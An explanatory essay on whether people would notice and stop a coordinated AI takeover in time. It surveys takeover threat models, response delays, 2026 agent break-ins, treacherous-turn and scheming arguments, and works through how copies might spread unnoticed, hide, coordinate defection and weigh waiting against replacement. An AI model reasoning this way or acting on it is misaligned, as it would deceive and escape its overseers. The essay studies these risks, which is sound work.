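# Would humans detect and stop a coordinated AI takeover before it gains scale?

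## What detecting and stopping a takeover would require

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over human affairs, against the wishes of the people meant to control them. People who study the possibility disagree about whether humans would notice an attempt and stop it while it was still small. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* that researchers find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away and work toward an agenda of its own.

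Suppose a software company runs two thousand copies of an AI model as programmers. While repairing a billing script, one copy finds a working password for a cloud account left over from a cancelled project and uses it to start forty more copies there. The new copies break nothing. They keep notes in a shared folder, do small paid coding jobs under invented names and look for other neglected accounts. At this stage, an employee who wondered about the cloud bill could stop them by closing the account. If, a year later, copies were running in a hundred data centres and paying helpers who did not know whom they worked for, no single employee could shut them all down.

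### What counts as a takeover

The forty copies are AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carry out many steps on their own. They are also coordinated, meaning they work toward a common end. Agents can coordinate by exchanging messages, as through the shared folder, or without any messages, because copies of one model reason alike and tend to reach the same conclusion from the same facts. A shared fault is not enough to make agents coordinated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that systems built on the same model or data can produce correlated errors with nothing directing the whole. Two thousand copies that all misread a date format, for example, would be a nuisance, but they would not be working toward a common end.

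*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophical paper by Bales, describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. Power means roughly whatever helps with a wide range of goals, such as money or control of a useful technology. One supremely capable system might seize power, or several might, each better than humans in a different field. According to Bales, their cooperation would depend on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer them as allies, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably, and assumes their rise to power for the sake of argument.

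A takeover in this sense begins with an act that somebody could in principle detect. A slow, voluntary handover of decisions to AI has no such act and raises different questions, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passively ceding control as a loss of control.

Scale is the point at which the systems hold so many copies, resources or allies that ordinary shutdown no longer removes them. The number of copies alone doesn't determine this, since four thousand copies in one account are below scale if closing the account ends them, while five copies on machines nobody can find may be beyond it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives an idea of what a response after that point would involve. It sorts emergencies by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The first class calls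 for measures such as shutting down networks and denying the systems computing power. In the worst class, governments would switch off electricity supplies and accept catastrophic damage to avert something worse. Humans might still win at that stage, but with so much damage that it matters whether they would have acted sooner.

### An incident, a rogue deployment, a takeover, extinction

Public argument often fails to distinguish between four outcomes. The mildest is an incident, in which an agent breaks a rule or oversteps its permissions. In the summer of 2026, for example, agents got out of their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), placed those events at Level 2 on a warning scale that runs up to Level 5, and judged that the agents were focused on completing their immediate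 task and had no broader goal.

A rogue deployment is a set of agents, such as the forty copies, running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term appears in *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The agents need not be seeking power. They might run unsupervised merely to finish a job, and the group might stay tiny or run out of money. A rogue deployment becomes a takeover only if the agents win decisive power.

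Even if AI systems took over, the claim that humans would go extinct needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that human populations are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Bales describes forms of disempowerment that people would survive, in which AI systems could hold illegitimate power over them, take away their capacity to build good lives, or make the decisions that shape civilisation in their place. Bales thinks the last of these raises the risk of extinction, because many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues, and that safeguard would be lost.

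Official documents mostly speak of "loss of control", a looser term that can apply to more than one of these outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits it to cases where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, a definition that Gruetzemacher adopts. Other definitions include less severe cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ in the outcomes they cover. It proposed three degrees instead: "deviation", which does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as extinction. Most incidents fit the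 first degree. A takeover that humans survive doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their scheme.

Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over lesser events and may also fail to recognise early warnings. If officials call every escape from a test environment a takeover, most people will soon stop taking their warnings seriously.

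### Four things people would need

To stop a takeover attempt before it reaches scale, people need a sign they can recognise, enough time, the will to act and a workable means of stopping the systems. Sienicki and Sienicki name the sign, the time and the means when they answer the objection that humans will remain in control. Will is a separate requirement because people can have the other three and still leave a system running.

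Stopping a takeover first requires someone to notice a sign of it. In late July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet. Across those six runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The earliest case dated from April, but nobody had been monitoring the runs as they happened, so the evidence stayed in the company's records for about three months without prompting a response.

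A sign as obvious as a blackout can also come too late. Gruetzemacher describes a loss of control in which many automated systems begin competing for a resource, such as electricity or the cash available in a financial market, and use it up before any human can step in.

A failure of will could occur at a hospital group that runs its scheduling, drug orders and patient records through one AI system. Its managers might learn that the system has been copying files to an unknown server. They would have the legal right to switch it off and the keys to the server room, but no other way to run the wards. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how dependence can leave formal authority intact while making it very hard to use. Independent fallback systems, and staff who still know how to work without the AI, make it easier to intervene.

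President Trump has said that "we always have something to stop them", as Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This is a fair description for a model running on known machines, because the owner can cut the power or revoke the model's permissions. Stopping a model is harder once copies run elsewhere. If the software company deletes its forty stray copies after one of them has started ten more on a stranger's server, the attempt continues there. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A method that would stop the systems early in an attempt can therefore be useless a few months later.

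### The response delay

How long people take is thus as important as what tools they hold. The response delay is the time from the first harmful act to effective containment, and it has four stages:

response delay = time to notice + time to identify the cause + time to decide + time to act

Sienicki and Sienicki use nearly the same sequence. In the case of the forty copies, suppose the cloud bill arrives after 30 days. Engineers then take four days to establish that no employee started the copies. Managers argue for two days about closing the account, because a customer relies on another service in it. Closing it takes an hour, which brings the total to about 36 days. Checking the bill daily would cut that to about a week, while a kill switch that closed the account in a second would save only about an hour. Whether 36 days is long depends on how fast the copies multiply. If their number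 doubled every week, forty would become about 1,400 in that time.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and each stage can fail. Sensing fails, for instance, when the indicator lags behind the event, as a monthly bill does. Even experts need time to identify the cause. The AI company Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had entered its systems, and a joint statement with OpenAI named the models responsible five days later. Decisions stall when nobody has defined in advance what counts as an emergency, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Chin and colleagues add that an intervention can fail because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

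In Gruetzemacher's account, acting also has two parts. Containment halts the systems by taking away what they run on, and neutralisation removes the threat itself. If people lift containment while a dormant copy survives on a forgotten device, they face the same threat again. This is why the delay ends only with *effective* containment.

The stages need not happen in order. A spending limit on the abandoned account would have stopped the forty copies before anyone knew what they were. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like this, modelled on trading halts in stock markets, for accidental losses of control. If a system works to defeat the response, Gruetzemacher expects people to need a planned series of escalating measures, so the response would again depend on how quickly people make decisions.

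### Why the evidence is indirect

No experiment can settle whether people would detect and stop a takeover in time, because no responsible researcher would release a power-seeking system to test it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and self-replication. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The rating covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind the models of late 2026. They add that responsible research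 may never be able to produce realistic evidence on the most dangerous properties.

Real incidents fill part of the gap, but the ones people discover are a skewed sample. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from openly available information, suggests that early power-seeking may leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer. Uuk and colleagues caution that people may be unable to detect the most severe cases or trace them to a source. A long list of caught agents could therefore mean that people catch nearly all of them or that they catch only the clumsy ones. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, leans toward the second explanation, arguing that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind AI capabilities.

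The absence of any takeover so far is just as hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and its operating environment as separate contributors to the risk. The lack of a takeover cannot show which of these was missing, or whether human vigilance helped prevent one.

The remaining evidence addresses parts of the problem. Arguments about how AI systems and people would behave identify the assumptions each side needs, but don't show that those assumptions are true. Simple growth models show how short the response delay must be for a given doubling time. The agent incidents of 2026 come closest to direct observation because they involved real agents and real victims, and have known dates from which to measure elapsed time. However, the agents were trying to finish assigned tasks, not gain power.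 Assessments made inside AI companies help assess whether anyone would notice a sign of a takeover, because they can establish how much of the agents' work people there would see.

Past cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and coups show how long people took to notice a spreading threat and what they were willing to give up to stop it, but this evidence is limited because the opponent was a human or a microbe. Emergency exercises test how people decide and act, though the participants know that nothing is really at stake. The response of companies and governments to the warnings of 2026 shows how willing they were to act under fairly easy conditions, since nobody was yet asking them to switch off a power grid.

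## The case that people would notice and respond in time

Many people who doubt that AI systems could seize power rely on a belief about human beings, which is that they notice threats and adapt to them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote a question that Eric Schmidt asked in 2016 as executive chairman of Google's parent company: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Schmidt thought that people would then turn the computers off. In full, the argument from human adaptability goes roughly like this:

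1. A takeover attempt would start small and stay within reach of ordinary shutdown for some time.
2. In that time, somebody would see a sign of the attempt and understand it.
3. People with the authority to act would do so, even at a cost.
4. They would have a means of stopping the systems, or could improvise one.
5. So people would stop the attempt before it reached scale.

For a single attempt, this argument is fragile because it needs all four premises to hold. If each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 per cent.

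The argument is much stronger if attempts come in a series. The early ones would come from weak or careless systems, and people would learn from those they caught. By the time a really dangerous system tried, it would face better monitoring and more experienced people. If people had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, they would have a 97 per cent chance of noticing at least one of ten attempts, but on average they would miss seven. One clear warning may be enough if the missed attempts fail on their own. If they keep growing, like the forty copies running on neglected cloud accounts, people have to find every one of them.

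### RAND's study of extinction

A common reason for confidence is that humans are numerous and widely spread. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, examines the most extreme case, human extinction. According to Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as success.

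The team first considered nuclear war. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and they concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

Engineered pathogens worried the RAND team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill almost everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, and could not rule it out.

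The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate effort to overheat the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave humans nowhere to live. The RAND report called this a true extinction threat that could falsify the team's hypothesis, though the team could not say how an AI would be instrumental in it.

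So the study gives less support to the optimists than its starting hypothesis suggests. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, to bring about. An AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection. Vermeer thinks an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

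Whether people would notice in time depends most on an AI's ability to avoid detection. RAND treats this ability as a requirement but doesn't estimate how likely an AI is to have it. The scenarios suggest that some plans are much harder to hide than others. Making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas would require factories, raw materials and shipping that inspectors could look for, while copying software into a stranger's cloud account leaves a much smaller trace.

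Some evidence suggests that AI systems are not yet good enough at hiding. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the judgement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control. According to Axios, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, concealing their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. This supports the premise that people have some time, but it needs to be checked again for each generation of models.

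### Surviving and staying in control

Humans could lose control even if they are hard to exterminate, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Dutch command surrendered within a day.

The comparison is limited because German troops had already been fighting inside the Netherlands for four days, and the Dutch had good reason to believe that more bombing would follow. An AI system would need an equally credible threat, or enough influence that it didn't need one. But RAND's numbers aren't evidence of whether it could get either, since they measure how many people would survive an attack, not how many could still resist.

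Two of the four requirements also do not apply when the aim is control. A system seeking control need not aim to cause extinction or be able to run without human maintainers. The RAND team argued that a pandemic severe enough to kill most people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI depends on, which is a serious obstacle to extermination. A system that took over and left people alive would still have power-station engineers and chip-factory workers. It would still need to influence physical systems, directly or through people, and to deceive people or act faster than they could respond.

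Human dispersal can even work against a response. The people most likely to outlast a plague live on remote islands or in isolated valleys, far from any data centre and with no authority over one. Stopping a takeover attempt depends on a much smaller group, including cloud providers, AI companies, network operators and officials who can give them orders. They would have to adapt while the machines are still within their reach.

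### Checkpoints for intervention

A second argument for confidence is more directly about control. Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of it from the popular press and rebuilt them as a single "checkpoints for intervention" argument. A dangerous superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field, could not appear and win in one step. Humanity would first have to pass several points at which it could stop:

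- the decision to build such a system at all;
- the surrender of control over the resources it runs on;
- the creation of a fully automated economy;
- the granting of access to weapons of mass destruction;
- the last chance to shut the system down.

Since each checkpoint offers an opportunity to intervene, the argument concludes that humans are able to prevent the disaster.

The psychologist Steven Pinker addresses only the first checkpoint, recommending that people simply not build an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and would therefore want to preserve humanity, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. The analogy only partly supports their argument, because people depend on plants but still decide where they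 may grow.

Swoboda and colleagues find the four later checkpoints unconvincing because they come after the superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on financial markets or impersonate people to get help. It would not need permission to enter weapons facilities, because it could break in through software flaws that nobody else had found. Before anyone tried to turn it off, it could store backups in many places and embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

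They rate the first checkpoint higher, but it has two weaknesses. First, developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, even though new abilities often appear unexpectedly and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings can produce plausible but false explanations. Second, everyone capable of building it would have to hold back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development, and no leading laboratory joined.

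The objections to the later checkpoints are close to true by definition if a system plans better than people in every field, since that includes planning for a struggle over the off switch. The objections are much weaker if the system is brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at judging how a bank's fraud team will react. Such a system could attempt a takeover and fail. The checkpoints argument is therefore most useful for the period before superintelligence, when AI systems have serious weaknesses.

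Even then, the argument as reconstructed assumes that people who reach a checkpoint know they have reached it, and they can't act at one they don't notice. The software company could have ended its problem by closing one account at any time over thirty days, but nobody knew there was a decision to make. Schmidt sounded less relaxed by 2023 and warned that AI posed an existential risk, although he worried more about malicious use than about a superintelligence.

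### Would rash systems attack first?

If the first AI systems to attempt a takeover did it badly, their failure would warn people in time for them to respond. titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that this is likely. The title refers to an online game player who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. An AI system that wanted power would also have to choose when to act. If it waited too long, its owners might replace it or a rival system might act first. Among many such systems, the most overconfident would act first and fail.

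titotal illustrates this with a toy model. A thousand hostile AI systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80 per cent chance of victory. The right answer is ten years. Their estimates are correct on average but vary, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years. Each system attacks when its own estimate runs out, so the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest of the thousand estimates. Over many runs the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, far too early. With ten systems it comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early in nearly every run.

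Each system has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that none of *n* systems attacks early is (1/2)ⁿ. This is about one in a thousand for ten systems and one in eight for three. titotal found that a well-prepared first attack becomes reasonably likely only when there are that few systems.

In a second version, new systems arrive over five years. The preparation time they need falls from ten years for the earliest to one year for the latest, and later systems also estimate it more accurately. The early, worse systems have a head start, and over 10,000 runs the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that should have waited another 7.6 years. titotal warns readers not to take the specific numbers seriously.

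The result depends heavily on the assumption that the systems' errors are independent. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate, in which case they would count as one system in the formula, with an even chance that nobody attacks early. titotal counts successive versions of a model as separate systems, which is reasonable if their judgement differs, but less so if a handful of companies trained all the leading models by similar methods.

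titotal considers other ways the model could fail. If one system's abilities grew explosively fast, it might go from harmless to unstoppable before any fool had time to attack, though titotal thinks this extremely unlikely. Some systems might hold out for near-certainty of victory, but it would take only one gambler to give the game away. The systems might also cooperate and restrain their rasher members. titotal doubts that such a cartel would hold together, since its members could not trust one another to be rational, and expects that people might well detect it.

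The larger gap is that the model does not include people, so it gives the date of the first attack but not whether anyone would recognise it or respond. For that, titotal relies on history. The September 11, 2001 attacks killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of airport security, and the Chernobyl accident helped hold back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll.

titotal's own fictional scenario is less reassuring. People dismiss the first escaped AIs as bad malware. After the first deaths, governments hold summits, and leading AI developers promise that the newest design will not rebel. A later system then releases a botched supervirus that kills several thousand people. Only after that, and a further round of attacks, do the major military powers agree to ban nearly all AI development. Humanity wins in this story, but it passes up several earlier chances to act.

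### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make an optimistic case that depends less on spotting any particular attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they proposed thinking of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than something like a separate species. Their main answer to catastrophic risk was resilience. In slides for a talk, which appear in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan asks how prepared the world is for such risks and answers that there is work to do "but we're on track".

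*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. It contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which the paper predicts will fail because models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Resilience spreads defences across society, through measures such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and rewarding people who report software flaws.

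Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, companies kept selling computers, but they improved their browsers and operating systems and got better at distributing fixes. Later, automated tools that found software flaws far faster than any human became freely available. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

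That essay is about people who misuse AI, but many of the same defences would also hinder AI agents acting on their own, in particular by slowing their growth. If better-protected accounts stretched the doubling time of the forty stray copies from one week to three, there would be about 130 copies at the end of the 36-day response delay instead of 1,400, even if the company took just as long to notice them. Resilience can partly make up for poor detection, unlike the other grounds for confidence.

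The weak point is timing. Society could recover from a period in which teenagers had the upper hand, because the teenagers could not make their advantage permanent. AI systems with the upper hand might stop people from catching up. Defences therefore need to be in place early, but Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They blame slow procedures and the number of separate bodies that would have to work together.

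The summer of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they count the agent break-ins as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, their behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. The argument from adaptability predicts roughly this pattern. However, the evidence comes from agents of one period, and the prediction will fail if later agents learn to hide before they become dangerous.

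Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They think known methods of AI control (security for AI agents) would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not used these methods adequately. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, provided that companies and governments invest in it.

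### What the forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament found large disagreements about AI risk between specialists and generalist forecasters. To find out why, the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In the results, published in 2024, the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

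Neither group changed its view much after hearing the other's case. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes the disagreement mainly to different views about AI's long-term future and about which side carries the burden of proof. The sceptics' low estimate is therefore weak evidence that people would catch a takeover in time, since human response was not the main point of disagreement.

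Sceptics can give the same survey answer while holding very different views about whether people would stop a takeover. One might put the chance of a serious attempt at 12 per cent and the chance that people would fail to stop it at 1 per cent. Another might put those chances at 0.24 per cent and 50 per cent. If every attempt that people failed to stop led to catastrophe, both would report a 0.12 per cent chance of catastrophe, even though the first has much more faith in human vigilance.

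A follow-up in September 2025 compared some of the 2022 predictions with what had happened. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. The comparison did not directly test how people respond to danger. But sceptics who expected humans to cope because AI would advance slowly now have less reason for confidence, since there may be less time to respond than they assumed.

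## Why early signs might be absent or misread

A dangerous AI system that behaved well until it could win would build up the same record as a safe one. People would then have no mistakes to learn from while the system was still weak enough to stop, and the argument from human adaptability relies on such mistakes. Even if the system did slip up, people might attribute the mistake to something else.

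### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI's sudden change from cooperation to attack. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, presents a scenario in which sensible people fail to see one coming. A driverless truck crashes into traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter machines, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it becomes more cooperative as they make it more intelligent. When they release it, it attacks them.

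Nobody in the story falsified the data, but all of it came from systems that could not have won a fight with people. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A system with goals that people would reject has good reason to cooperate while they can switch it off, and that reason disappears once they can't.

An AI's early cooperation need not be a pretence. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, points out that Bostrom's definition of a "treacherous turn" doesn't require the earlier good behaviour to be part of a plan for gaining power. A system might be helpful because that is the best way it has found to reach its goal, and later find a better way. Anyone who searched it for a secret plot before then would find nothing, because there wouldn't be one yet.

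### Tests that a system can recognise

In 2022 the researchers Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra applied this idea to AI training, which is largely trial and error. A model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky imagined developers who change a model's training and then catch it deceiving them less often. The model might have become more honest, or it might have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean. Investigators exposed his doping programme more than five years after his last win.

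Even a model that is honest throughout testing might change once it has power, as King Lear's daughters did when he gave up his throne. Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators could test the cars on real roads, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a takeover. A staged opportunity to take over is informative only if the system believes it is real.

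Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human ratings. Whenever the raters misjudge something, Alex can get higher ratings by telling them what they want to hear than by telling the truth, so it learns to look safe. Suppose Magma then catches Alex bypassing a security measure and penalises it. Alex could learn never to bypass security, or never to do so when people might find out and punish it, and the penalty fits both lessons equally well. Cotra expected such penalties to make Alex more patient, which would give researchers fewer warning signs without reducing the danger.

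Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not, assuming that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopted the first and third assumptions as a starting point for discussion, without claiming that they were true. Cotra therefore explains how warning signs could vanish, but deliberately leaves out how alert people would respond to the ones they saw.

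Part of the argument now has support from real systems. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI goes further and predicts that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave if humans could not constrain them.

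Planning a betrayal takes much more than recognising a test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments. The researchers trained agents by trial and error, used a signal or another agent in place of the human observer, and rewarded the trained agents for betraying it. No agent learned to do so on its own, though the researchers could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data. Such simple agents are poor evidence about models that can reason about their own developers, but the experiment shows that rewarding betrayal isn't always enough to produce it.

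*It's 2030 and we fucked up*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that today's models misbehave in ways still related to their task, for example by following the letter of a request and ignoring its purpose. This is fairly good evidence that these models are not scheming, since a careful schemer would have little reason to cheat so openly, but it is much weaker evidence about later models.

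### Is there a range of ability that produces warnings?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, claimed that only a narrow range of ability separates systems too weak to do the sort of damage that frightens people from systems too capable to fail if they attempt a takeover. If AI improves quickly, few or no systems will attempt a takeover while they are in that range.

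Critics of the claim compared AI systems to people. Many people are able and willing to embezzle money or commit murder, but hardly any could take over a country, and the authorities often catch embezzlers and murderers. On this view, AI systems would steal from employers and threaten users long before any could seize power, and their failed attempts would make the problem obvious.

Much of this disagreement is about how bad an event must be to count as a warning. The band may well be narrow if only a failed attempt to seize a country counts, but it is wide if catching an AI accountant stealing is enough. A sceptic could dismiss one such theft as an isolated case, but would find it harder to dismiss a hundred.

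However, the human deceivers people know about are a skewed sample, as are the known AI incidents. If developers trained out theft and threats wherever they found them, the systems that still meant harm would be the patient ones. The early scandals would be useful only if people drew a general lesson from them instead of only fixing each fault.

Gradual progress does not guarantee a warning either. Sailors planning a mutiny gain strength slowly, as morale falls and more of the crew join them, yet the captain may see nothing until they act, because they can keep a secret and count their supporters. To take over without warning, an AI system would likewise need to be able to win, to hide, and to judge whether it is ready. If it learns to hide and to judge its own strength before it is able to win, its first attempt will probably be dangerous. If it learns those skills later, people will see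 clumsy attempts first.

Current models' abilities are uneven enough to make clumsy attempts at power plausible. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes models that are very good at tasks with a checkable result, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a hack helps a larger plan. Such a model might carry out dangerous steps of a plan that had no chance of succeeding. Taylor expects these attempts to come before well-calculated ones. Clumsy attempts could do a lot of harm, but they would also be easy to notice.

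Events in the summer of 2026 have already weakened the most pessimistic version of the claim, that nothing alarming happens until it is too late. Ajeya Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the break-in at Hugging Face "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The break-in is weaker evidence about patient agents, which would avoid giving such a warning.

### Would similar models all turn at once?

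titotal's toy model assumes that hostile AI systems make independent errors, which some alignment researchers think is unrealistic. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of a few models rather than train their own. Competitors would imitate whatever method had worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Companies would also use each generation of models to help build the next, which could pass on the same hidden goals. If the models were deceptive, they would then all be deceptive in much the same way. They could wait for the best moment and defect together, and the first sign of trouble would be the takeover itself.

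Other researchers doubt that similar design leads to such unity. Companies adapt the same basic model to very different jobs, and this later training may change how it behaves. Humans are also built alike, and they still fail to cooperate. Even two identical copies could be rivals if each cared about its own reward. A model might also deceive people before it could hide the deception well, and developers could then catch it in the laboratory, however many copies existed.

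Whether any copy moves too early depends heavily on whether the copies share their judgement. Suppose 2,000 copies are waiting to act, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the moment has come. If they decide separately, the chance that none of them moves early is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. If they all follow one shared judgement, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Copies of one model would probably fall somewhere in between, because they reason alike but see different things. A copy that handles invoices, for example, might read a misleading document that no other copy has seen.

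Simultaneous defection also requires the copies to agree on a time. If they exchanged messages to do this, people could intercept the messages. If they instead relied on each copy reasoning the same way, they would need a public event that all of them could recognise as the signal, and some would probably misjudge it. The argument is strongest for copies of one model that have the same information and can communicate without anyone noticing.

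### The cost of waiting

An AI system that waits risks being replaced. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might also change the system's goal, which would be a defeat by the standards of its current goal. The system has to weigh these risks against the better odds it would have later.

The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. An AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over if it tries now, and a 40 per cent chance if it tries in a year. It can try in a year only if nobody has replaced it by then:

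value of waiting = chance of not being replaced × chance of success in a year

If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being replaced first, waiting gives it a 0.4 × 40, or 16 per cent, chance of success. That is better than the 5 per cent chance it has now, so it waits and people see nothing. If the chance of being replaced is 90 per cent, waiting gives it only a 0.1 × 40, or 4 per cent, chance, so it acts now. It then has a 95 per cent chance of failing, and a failure will warn people if they recognise it as a takeover attempt. The two choices are equally good when the chance of replacement is 87.5 per cent.

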